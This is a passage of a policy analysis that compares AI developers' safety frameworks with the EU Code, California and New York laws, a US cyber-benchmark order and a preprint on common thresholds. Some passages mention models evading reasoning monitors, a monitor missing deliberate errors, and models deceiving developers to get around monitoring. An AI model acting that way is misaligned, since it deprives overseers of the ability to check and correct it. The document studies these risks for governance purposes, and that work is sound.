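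The numbers can also confuse readers. The top score for capability gain is 3 in the Forum's framework. In Anthropic's draft, the top score was 4, and CJS-3 was the overall level called High.

In the Forum's two-part scheme, a jailbreak rating is evidence about deployment. If researchers found an easy, broad jailbreak for a model that OpenAI had rated High, the rating would stay High, but OpenAI's claim that its safeguards were sufficient would look much weaker. A single jailbreak rating cannot settle that claim, because it describes only one technique. A company that pays many researchers to look for jailbreaks will probably find more of them than one that doesn't.

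The scale is provisional, and the Forum advises against relying on it yet. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Until a final version appears, an article that cites a rating should name the version of the scale.

### Companies writing the terms that others judge them by

Many critics object to who writes these definitions. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal published in November, says that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that a handful of developers write their own standards with almost no oversight. It proposes that government agencies set hazard levels and the safeguards for each, as they do for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly relies on the companies' frameworks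 to hold them accountable, which raises the stakes.

Meserole told Congress that the Forum has a policy against lobbying, and he declined to advocate particular measures. But its members still have a stake in how the shared terms are defined. The Forum's papers mostly describe what members already do, so a "consensus" is unlikely to be stricter than the members' own policies. A shared term such as "significant" also leaves each company free to decide when it has crossed the threshold.

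The best reply is that the companies hold the evidence. They have models without safeguards, private test results and reports of attempted misuse. Definitions written without this knowledge might be impossible to test. Meserole makes a version of this argument when he says the public and policymakers need trusted channels for information from industry. All the Forum's members have agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

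This reply gives companies a stronger claim to lead in defining dangerous abilities than in defining adequate protection. Outsiders usually cannot test what a model could do without its safeguards unless the developer gives them access or publishes the weights, but they can test the safeguards on a public model themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the startup Gray Swan now runs 17 safety benchmarks on leading models, with its own funding, and found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

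The Forum's three papers from 2025 contain no test results that would help a reader decide how much uplift is "significant". Its members hold this evidence, which is a reason for them to use it. They could have pooled anonymised results from their uplift trials and proposed a figure, even a provisional one. Antitrust law may explain some of their caution, since Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share. But the law would not prevent the Forum from giving an example of a result that should count as significant and one that should not.

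The jailbreak framework is an improvement in this respect because it has published scores that others can apply. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* had criticised developers for grading reported jailbreaks themselves by opaque rubrics, and called on them to share how they judge severity. A common rubric meets part of this criticism, but if a developer does the scoring and keeps the details private, outsiders still have to trust the result. Developers have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret. To get around this, CNAS (2026), a US think tank, proposed in June that the US government collect reports of new jailbreaks centrally and assess their severity itself.

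OpenAI, a Forum member, also wants more outside checking. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, called for harmonised frameworks for transparency and accountability, and for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. OpenAI has commercial reasons to want the same rules for its competitors, but a public evaluator with access to several companies' models could apply those companies' definitions side by side, which the Forum has not done in these papers.

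## Using the terms set by law, codes of practice and standards

Laws and official codes now define some of the terms developers use, but none of the published texts sets the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous. The European Union's code names the dangers that developers must assess, and California and New York laws define how much harm counts as catastrophic. Under all three, developers still write their own capability thresholds. The US federal government has ordered a threshold for hacking ability, but the tests behind it are classified.

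| Instrument | Legal force | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Four named dangers, and the form of the risk tiers | Where each tier lies and how much risk is acceptable |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Binding | The size and causes of a catastrophe | Thresholds and safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | The same definition as California's | Thresholds and safeguards |
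| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for companies | A classified federal threshold for cyber ability | Whether a company takes part |

### The EU Code's four dangers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as one way of meeting those duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information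 or recalling a model.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four dangers that every provider of such a model must assess: CBRN attacks or accidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The three leading companies' own policies each cover this list differently.

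| Danger named in the Code | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Chemical and biological only | Biological and chemical only | All four |
| Cyber offence | No threshold | High and Critical | One level |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | One level |
| Loss of control | A threshold on sabotage | Only through AI self-improvement | Levels for misalignment |

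All three companies set thresholds for automated AI research. The Code mentions it as a possible cause of loss of control, but not as one of its named dangers.

The Code's description of cyber offence covers models that significantly lower the barriers for attackers or significantly increase the damage attackers can do. A provider therefore has to consider both beginners who could not attack before and experts who can now attack more effectively. But the Code does not define "significantly" or give a baseline, so it leaves open the same questions as the Frontier Model Forum's papers.

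The Code is much more exact about the people who might steal a model. Signatories must protect their models against "non-state external threats", which it defines as the equivalent of about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start with no access to the company. Readers can therefore compare two companies' security goals on this point. There are no similar figures for an attacker who would use the model to build a weapon or break into a network.

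### Risk tiers and acceptance criteria

Signatories must write acceptance criteria, the rules by which they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. For the four named dangers, these criteria must include systemic risk tiers, and Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for them. The tiers must describe what a model can do, although they may also take account of its tendencies or of risk estimates. They must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

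The provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, applies its criteria and adds a safety margin. The margin has to allow for abilities that tests missed, improvements after testing, and people getting around the safeguards. Suppose a provider requires a model's filters to stop 95% of skilled attempts at misuse, and testers find that they stop 96%. If the provider adds a margin of three points in case testers overlooked some tricks, the filters need to stop 98%, and the model fails. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so another provider could add one point and release the same model.

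When the risk is not acceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risk again. This requirement is firmer than the promises in several company frameworks to "consider" a pause, but the provider still decides what risk is acceptable.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that providers choose how much risk to accept, but values the requirement that they choose in advance. This makes it harder for a company to loosen its criteria to suit a model it wants to release. The protection is limited because signatories can revise their frameworks, much as Anthropic reworded CB-2, but the Code requires them to explain each revision in a changelog and send the full new text to the Commission's AI Office within five business days.

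#### Comparison with an earlier model

The Code lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the provider must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full assessment.

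This is a kind of marginal risk, but the Code limits it more tightly than companies' own clauses about rivals do. A provider can use another company's model as the reference only if it knows enough about that model's design, abilities and safeguards. OpenAI and Google could hardly meet this condition for each other's unpublished models.

A provider that relies on this comparison need not publish a summary of its report on the new model. A missing summary may therefore mean that the provider considers the model no more dangerous than an older one, and not that the provider failed to assess it.

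### What makes a tier measurable

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" and "state of the art", but not "measurable". A strict reading would require a tier to include a figure, such as "novices succeed at least twice as often with the model as without it". A looser reading would require only that the provider have tests that can show whether a model has reached the tier.

The rest of the text supports the looser reading. Providers may express risk estimates in words, and the Code gives "moderate" and "critical" as examples. The Code is stricter about the tests themselves, whose results should be reproducible so that other researchers can validate them. A tier that depends on a company's unexplained judgement would be hard to call measurable even on the looser reading.

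The Future of Life Institute compared five companies' 2025 frameworks with the Code and found that most of their thresholds were qualitative. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds were not clearly tied to particular test results. xAI's thresholds had figures, but these were not tied to any specific scenario of harm and did not trigger any specific safeguard. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public framework.

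xAI's figures also show that a number alone does not satisfy the Code. They are easy to measure but describe a protected system, while the Code asks for tiers that describe a model's capabilities. OpenAI's thresholds have the opposite weakness, because they describe capabilities in words that two testers could apply differently. A tier that met both conditions would name an ability and the test result that demonstrates it.

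The Code will probably help regulators compare models more than it helps the public. Before release, a provider must send the AI Office a Model Report with all relevant test results, a description of how the provider ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The report must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full ability. An official with reports from two companies could distinguish each model's abilities from the effect of its safeguards, which outsiders often cannot do. The public receives only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Providers may remove sensitive commercial details from these summaries.

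### OpenAI's two documents side by side

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as both the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires and the "frontier AI framework" required by California law. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach and can go beyond legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework uses numbered tiers instead of High and Critical. It does not state how the two sets of labels correspond, but much of the wording is the same in both documents.

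| Frontier Governance Framework | Closest level in the Preparedness Framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, Tier 1 | None | Covers material help with known methods of attack |
| Cyber, Tier 2 | High | Specifies help to "small organizations" |
| Cyber, Tier 3 | Critical | Almost none |
| CBRN, Tier 1 | None | Covers minor help to experts |
| CBRN, Tier 2 | High | Almost none; the 2021 baseline is the same |
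| CBRN, Tier 3 | Critical | Almost none |
| Loss of control, Tiers 1 to 3 | None; self-improvement is the nearest | Combines skill at long tasks with the ability to avoid detection |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No levels described |

For weapons and cyberattacks, readers can usually treat Tier 2 as OpenAI's High level and Tier 3 as its Critical level. The exception is that Tier 2 mentions small organisations, which partly specifies whom the model has to help, while OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks doesn't. A model that removed bottlenecks only for a large state agency might therefore be High but not Tier 2.

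Tier 1 is a new label for models below High, which have had no grade since OpenAI abolished Low and Medium. Tier 1 models are not necessarily harmless, since OpenAI's examples of the tier for cyberattacks include help with coordinated campaigns against several organisations.

The Frontier Governance Framework also sets much lower thresholds for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. An attack that caused $5 billion in damage would be severe under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall far short of the Preparedness Framework's financial threshold.

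The loss-of-control tiers have no real counterpart in the Preparedness Framework, but test results published under that framework can still be relevant to them. Tier 2 requires, among other things, that a model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its reasoning. The Astra test in which a monitor caught fewer than 11% of deliberate errors is evidence about one of those methods. It does not show that Astra is at Tier 2, which also requires expert-level work on long tasks. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

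#### Two gaps between the tiers and the Code

OpenAI's document has a heading for harmful manipulation among its risk tiers but describes no levels under it, so there is no OpenAI tier to compare with Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI considers this danger better handled by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model over time, but the Code requires measurable tiers for all four named dangers, including manipulation.

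The other gap concerns Astra, which OpenAI found meets its Critical level for cyberattacks. The wording of that level matches Tier 3, the highest in the published document, which implies that Astra is at Tier 3. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so if OpenAI applied its tiers as written, it would need a fourth one for cyberattacks, describing something more dangerous than a model that can attack many hardened systems by itself.

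Neither gap proves that OpenAI has broken the Code, because the public document is a summary and the full version for the AI Office may contain tiers that the summary omits. Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. OpenAI's summary contains no such forecasts, though the full version may. These forecasts would be very useful for comparing companies, since they would show which one expected to reach a dangerous level first.

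#### Other companies' compliance documents

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is a similar document, and Jackson and colleagues report that it has cyber tiers. The statement "Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks" is therefore true only of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

A company could also write a single framework to cover several laws. METR (2025) published a template that draws mainly on the EU Code, but also on California's law and the common elements of existing company policies. METR warned that the template might not fully comply with the rules and said it did not believe the text would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A company could adopt all of the template's headings and still choose weak thresholds.

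A reader who compares companies' legal tiers without checking whether each company has a separate compliance document may be comparing one company's minimum for regulators with another's own policy, which may be stricter.

### One definition of catastrophe in two states

California and New York have given "catastrophic risk" almost the only shared numerical definition in this field. The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), refers to a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to one of two results. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

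- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition in the same words.

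The figure in OpenAI's summary covers only deaths, while the statutes also count serious injuries. A chemical attack that badly injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the legal definition but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI also refers to catastrophic risk as California defines it, so the law's wording is the safer guide.

The condition about human oversight matters when comparing the state laws' definition with companies' thresholds. If a criminal gang used a model to speed up every step of a cyberattack but directed each step itself, the attack would probably fall outside the definition even if it caused $2 billion in damage. The EU Code would cover the same model as a cyber risk, and the model might also reach Google DeepMind's level, which depends on added harm. For weapons, however, expert-level help to a person is enough to meet the state laws' definition.

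The harm must also come from one incident. If a model enabled a thousand extra attacks that each caused $1 million in damage, they would add $1 billion of harm, but no single attack would come near the legal threshold. Gradual growth in ordinary cybercrime therefore never counts as catastrophic under these laws, however large the total.

Finally, the definition contains a partial baseline. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad type of model that includes chatbots. A developer can therefore argue that a textbook already contains what its model explains, but not that a rival's chatbot does. This is close to Google DeepMind's comparison with a world without generative AI. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not settle how to count step-by-step troubleshooting, which may be the more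 important kind of help for a novice in a laboratory.

The laws also define a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and apply their strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These figures are easy to check but are poor measures of danger, since a company could exceed both even if its model failed every biology test.

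#### Differences between the two laws

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but some differences remain.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
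| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
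| Registration | None | A statement to the state, renewed every two years, and a share of the running costs |
| New rules | State agency recommends updates to who and what the law covers | A dedicated office may write regulations |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not in the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* |

New York's demand for detail could make frameworks easier to compare, if the state enforces it. A company might satisfy California's law by saying that it tests for uplift to novices, but New York could expect it to explain which tests it uses and how it judges them. The new office may also consider further publication requirements. It could in principle ask every developer to state a baseline, although the act does not mention one.

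Both laws use "critical" in yet another sense. A "critical safety incident" is an event, such as a model's escape from control that injures someone, and it can involve a model far below any company's Critical level. Developers must also report one type of incident that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

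Under both states' laws, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. Theft of the weights of a model that OpenAI rated Critical would not count if the thieves had not yet used them. The EU Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days. A count of incidents reported in California therefore cannot be compared with a count from Brussels.

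### Penalties for breaking one's own rules

Both states require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Each state's attorney general can seek penalties from developers that fail to do so or that make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. This is an advance over the Seoul commitments because company promises that were once voluntary now have legal weight.

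The disadvantage is that the duty depends on what each company chose to write. Suppose two companies each release a model that, in a trial, makes novices 2.4 times as likely to complete a dangerous task. One company's framework bars release above a ratio of 2, and the other's requires "appropriate" safeguards. The first company has broken the law, while the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate. A record of violations would make the company with the clearer rule look less safe.

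The law may therefore encourage companies to write vague thresholds. State laws partly address this by requiring a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so it can no longer quietly delete a figure. California also requires large developers to publish a summary of the risk assessment and its results when they release a new frontier model, which they may include in the system card. Neither rule requires a company to write an exact threshold.

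OpenAI's use of two documents further complicates enforcement. The company names the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, but its promise to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards appears in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework contains no equally explicit commitment, so breaking the promise might not count as a breach of the "frontier AI framework". California could still act if OpenAI had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that is a different and probably harder case.

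### The classified federal threshold

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 orders several departments to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, which confirms earlier reports of a secret benchmark. The departments must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for this definition.

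According to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, working with officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the federal cybersecurity agency. Companies can ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies, and can work with the government to choose trusted partners for early access. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that the system is voluntary and quotes a clause ruling out mandatory licensing.

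A government benchmark could allow comparisons that company frameworks cannot, because one body would apply the same tests to models from different developers. Keeping the benchmark secret has the same practical advantages as keeping companies' own tests private.

Outsiders, however, would see at most which models the government had designated. Suppose the benchmark had 100 tasks and the threshold was 60. A model that solved 62 would be designated and one that solved 58 would not, so a gap of four tasks could look like a major difference in capability. If officials then raised the threshold to 70, a later model that solved 68 would not be designated, although it was more capable than the first. Readers who ranked the three models by status would wrongly place the first above the last and have no way to detect the error.

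Submission is voluntary, so a model may also lack the designation only because its developer never submitted it. The government could reduce both problems without revealing any tasks by publishing the names of the models it had tested, the dates of the tests and the date of any change to the threshold.

The two systems also define "frontier model" differently. California's definition depends on the computing power used in training, and the federal one depends on the results of secret cyber tests. A model can therefore meet California's definition without being a "covered frontier model" under the federal one.

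### Where standards fit

Governments expect technical standards to supply some of the missing detail. California and New York require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. Under the EU Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. The AI Act also provides for a harmonised European standard, which could eventually replace the Code as a way of showing compliance. That standard would be a suitable place to define a measurable tier.

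OpenAI says in its legal framework that its approach is informed by ISO 42001 and by the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ISO 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, such as assigning responsibilities and reviewing risks. NIST's framework offers a process for managing risk and leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. Neither specifies how much help to a novice is too much. OpenAI also aligns its information security programme with ISO 27001 and related standards, which cover the protection of data and systems in general.

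European standards work under the AI Act, undertaken by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has concentrated on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This work is separate from the rules for general-purpose models. A certificate that a hiring tool meets one of these standards would not provide evidence about the biological or cyber capabilities of the model inside it.

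Developers can already refer to a common scale for security. The Code asks providers to explain how far their protections align with international standards or other guidance, and gives RAND's report on securing model weights as an example. Google DeepMind and Anthropic already use RAND's levels in their recommendations. Companies can therefore describe protection against theft in the same terms, even though they describe the danger of a stolen model differently.

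## Turning different wordings into one measured minimum

Companies can describe their protection against theft on RAND's scale, but they have no common scale for how dangerous a model is. Anterola and colleagues propose a way to build one in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a preprint from July 2026. They look for a common floor, a minimum trigger point that every developer would measure in the same way, rather than asking companies to agree on a phrase such as "significant help". Developers could still set stricter rules. Without a common floor, they worry that companies will protect unevenly against the same danger and lower one another's standards.

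Anterola and colleagues propose one test for cyberattacks and another for automated AI research. For biological weapons, they could only describe the evidence needed to set a minimum.

### Expected harm as a common unit

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the preprint's unit is expected harm, the average damage a model would add in a year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, had argued that limits on risk are more principled than limits on ability. Estimating expected harm means multiplying three figures:

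attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

Anterola and colleagues then separate what the model adds from what would happen anyway. For example, they estimate that criminals try to take over large companies' networks for ransom 50,000 times a year, that half of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs $4 million:

50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million = $100 billion

If the public had access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, they assume, there would be 10% more attempts, and 60% of the extra ones would succeed:

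5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The 60% comes from the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs. The calculation counts only the extra attempts. If the original 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, they would add another $20 billion.

Anterola and colleagues repeat this for ten types of attack. The table groups the results by the attackers' skill.

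| Attackers | Typical crimes | Yearly harm without the model | Harm the model adds under public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low skill, high volume | Phishing, common malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Organised fraudsters | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Skilled intruders | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
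| Elite groups | Zero-day attacks, supply-chain attacks | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| State-level operators | Disruption of critical infrastructure | $30 billion | Under $0.1 billion |
| Total | | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

#### How the form of release changes the result

How much harm a model adds depends on who can use it, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the public-access figures by an estimate of how much misuse each form of release allows.

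| Form of release | Misuse compared with public access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 times | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with stronger filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the property damage in California's definition of a catastrophe. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of the public-access level:

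$1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion ≈ 0.015

By these estimates, restricting the model to vetted customers would be enough, since it leaves about 0.5% of the misuse. But if vetting and monitoring stopped 98% of misuse instead of 99.5%, that would not be enough, because the added harm would be about $1.4 billion. Anterola and colleagues treat 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, and do not claim that any existing access programme meets it.

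*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal from October, also addresses who can use a model. It notes that company frameworks mostly specify what developers must do as models improve, but barely address who may obtain the new abilities. It would reuse the companies' thresholds and tests to assign models to access tiers.

#### How far to trust the dollar figures

Anterola and colleagues estimated almost all the inputs themselves. The $500 billion total for cybercrime comes from outside research, but its plausible range spans a factor of ten. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to that total, and set the multipliers for release using their own judgment. They say nobody should use the numbers for release decisions without independent validation.

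The 1.5% target depends on the estimated total cost of cybercrime. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, a developer could allow about 7% of public-access misuse, but only about 0.7% if it costs $1 trillion. The comparison with California's figure is also loose, because the law refers to a single incident while the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use $1 billion only to indicate an order of magnitude.

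They are more confident that the extra harm from public access would exceed $1 billion. This holds across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime. It also holds if defenders use AI to cancel out all the extra harm from the two least skilled groups, which would leave about $18 billion.

The conclusion also depends on a third uncertain estimate, a skilled intruder's chance of success. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack gives 8.4% instead of 60%, and the paper does not resolve the difference. If the chance is 8.4%, defences fully stop the less skilled groups, and cybercrime totals $100 billion, the added harm would be about $0.55 billion, below the limit. Each of these assumptions favours the developer, so the combination is unlikely, but the conclusion holds only if no more than two of them change at once.

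The method's larger weakness is that the total depends little on the ability being measured. The estimated added harm is $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview, which completed six of ten runs of the simulated attack, $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, which completed two, and about $49.9 billion for a model that completes none. Most of the harm comes from phishing and fraud, and those estimates are the same in all three cases. A $1 billion limit would therefore have flagged even models that could not finish the simulated attack.

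### One completed attack as the cyber floor

Anterola and colleagues avoid this problem by not basing their cyber floor on the dollar figures. They looked instead for a test that left leading models room to improve, had been validated by outsiders, and was directly relevant to real attacks. Cybench, a widely used set of hacking puzzles, fails because leading models solve about 93% of it. The Institute's simulated attack came closest to meeting all three criteria. It covers a whole intrusion, and no model had finished all 32 steps before 2026, though other researchers have yet to replicate the results.

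Under the proposed rule, a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes the whole attack at least once under standard conditions. Every developer would use the same software around the model, the same number of runs, and a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Claude Opus 4.6 would not have met this minimum in February 2026, because it did not complete the attack in any of its ten runs. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would both have met it in April, although only OpenAI had a cyber threshold of its own.

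Unlike the companies' definitions, the floor doesn't require anyone to decide whether a target is "reasonably hardened" or a bottleneck has disappeared, and outsiders can run the test. Because any completion counts, there is also no need to defend a particular success rate, such as 5%.

#### What the confidence bound adds

A count of successes from ten runs is only rough evidence of a model's true success rate. The paper therefore bases the rule on the Clopper-Pearson method, which turns the count into a range of plausible rates. The model crosses the floor when the lower end of that range is above zero. The aim is to keep the result from depending on "a single noisy draw".

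It doesn't. For one success in ten runs, the usual 95% range starts at the rate that would produce at least one success only 2.5% of the time:

1 − 0.975^(1/10) ≈ 0.0025

The lower bound is 0.25%. It is above zero exactly when the model has completed at least one run, so testing whether the bound exceeds zero is the same as testing whether the model ever succeeded.

| Completed runs out of ten | Range of plausible success rates (95%) | Crosses the floor? |
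|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 31% | No |
| 1 | 0.25% to 45% | Yes |
| 2 | 2.5% to 56% | Yes |
| 3 | 6.7% to 65% | Yes |
| 6 | 26% to 88% | Yes |

A single successful run can therefore put a model over the floor. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would cross it in about 18% of ten-run tests and about 64% of fifty-run tests. This may be acceptable for a trigger that leads only to stronger safeguards, because even one success shows that the model can sometimes carry out the whole attack.

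A missed danger is the more serious error. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten runs about 35% of the time:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Two developers with identical models could then get opposite results. Using the upper end of the range would give better protection, because a developer could be required to show that even the highest plausible success rate is low before it clears a model. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the developer would need 59 runs without a success.

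Requiring a higher lower bound would reduce false alarms, but someone would again have to choose a number. If the lower bound had to exceed 5%, a model would need three successes out of ten. GPT-5.5 would then meet the minimum by the Institute's count of three successes but not by OpenAI's count of two.

#### The token limit and the higher steps

The threshold also depends on the token limit. In the Institute's research, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that never finishes the attack with 100 million tokens might finish it with more, and a well-funded attacker could exceed the developers' limit. Using a fixed limit makes models comparable, but it does not show that a model below the floor is safe.

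Anterola and colleagues also want steps above this floor, because finding new software flaws and breaking into well-defended targets are separate abilities that improve at different rates. They cite a system that coordinated several AI agents and found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. To measure the ability to find flaws, they suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws, on which the best success rate was about 20%, but they don't give a score that would trigger safeguards. By September 2026, when OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level, the higher steps mattered more to a regulator than the lowest one.

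### Why there is no biological floor yet

For biological weapons, the paper starts from the same formula but counts casualties instead of dollars. It divides an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiplies the chances of getting through each one. A model's effect on the result depends on which stages it helps with.

Suppose that a group has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of completing all the physical work that follows:

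0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005

If a model made the plan certain to succeed, the group's overall chance would rise only from 0.5% to 1%, because the laboratory work would still be hard. Anterola and colleagues argue that current models help most with information, so a floor should depend on the stages that hold attackers back, which are acquiring materials, preparing the agent and delivering it.

They go too far when they write that gains at the other stages leave the overall chance unchanged. In the example, the overall chance doubled, which would have crossed a floor set at a doubling. The argument holds only if attackers could already get through the planning stage without the model. The restriction to the difficult stages is a judgment about where help matters most and does not follow from the formula alone.

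The physical stages may also protect less than a simple multiplication implies, because an attacker who fails by one route can try another. With three independent routes through a stage, each with a 10% chance, the chance of getting through by at least one of them is 27%:

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

The authors also expect laboratory automation and AI design tools to weaken these barriers over time.

No existing test measures the whole process well enough for a floor.

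| Test | Room left to measure improvement? | Accepted by more than one company? | Covers the whole process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Yes; leading models score about 52%, experts 22% | Yes | No |
| Long written questions on biological threats | No | Partly; OpenAI developed it with a biosecurity company | No |
| Anthropic's expert uplift trials | Yes | No; outsiders cannot repeat them | Nearly |

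No one has yet used a method that several companies accept to estimate how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success at each stage of an attack. A 2024 RAND study came close. Some teams planned attacks with an AI model and others with only the internet, and the study found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. But it rated whole plans, so it could not show which stages the models had made easier.

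Cyber researchers can check their estimates against breach reports and insurance claims. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for this, so the figures have to come from structured interviews with experts in biosecurity, biological weapons and defence. The interviews can show how much the experts disagree, but there are almost no attacks to test their answers against. According to the preprint, a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem.

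Anterola and colleagues describe the floor they would set if they had these estimates. Researchers would run many simulations, each using a different set of values drawn from the experts' ranges, and record how much the AI model raised the overall chance of success. The floor would apply if the increase exceeded a limit set in advance, such as a doubling, at the 90th percentile of the simulations. With 10,000 simulations, it would apply once about 1,000 showed at least a doubling. This would happen well before a doubling became the most likely outcome, which suits a danger this severe.

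This result is useful to anyone who hopes to harmonise the thresholds by rewording them. The companies already use similar words for helping novices, and more redrafting would not supply the missing measurement.

### Five times the trend for three months

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues drop expected harm because faster research could cause damage in too many ways to estimate. Their common minimum is a model that speeds up AI progress to at least five times the normal trend and sustains that pace for at least three months.

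The wording comes close to OpenAI's threshold, which requires a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for "several months". Anthropic requires two years' progress in one. The two seem very different, but they add the same amount of progress beyond the normal trend:

Anthropic: (2 × 12 months) − 12 months = 12 months

OpenAI: (5 × 3 months) − 3 months = 12 months

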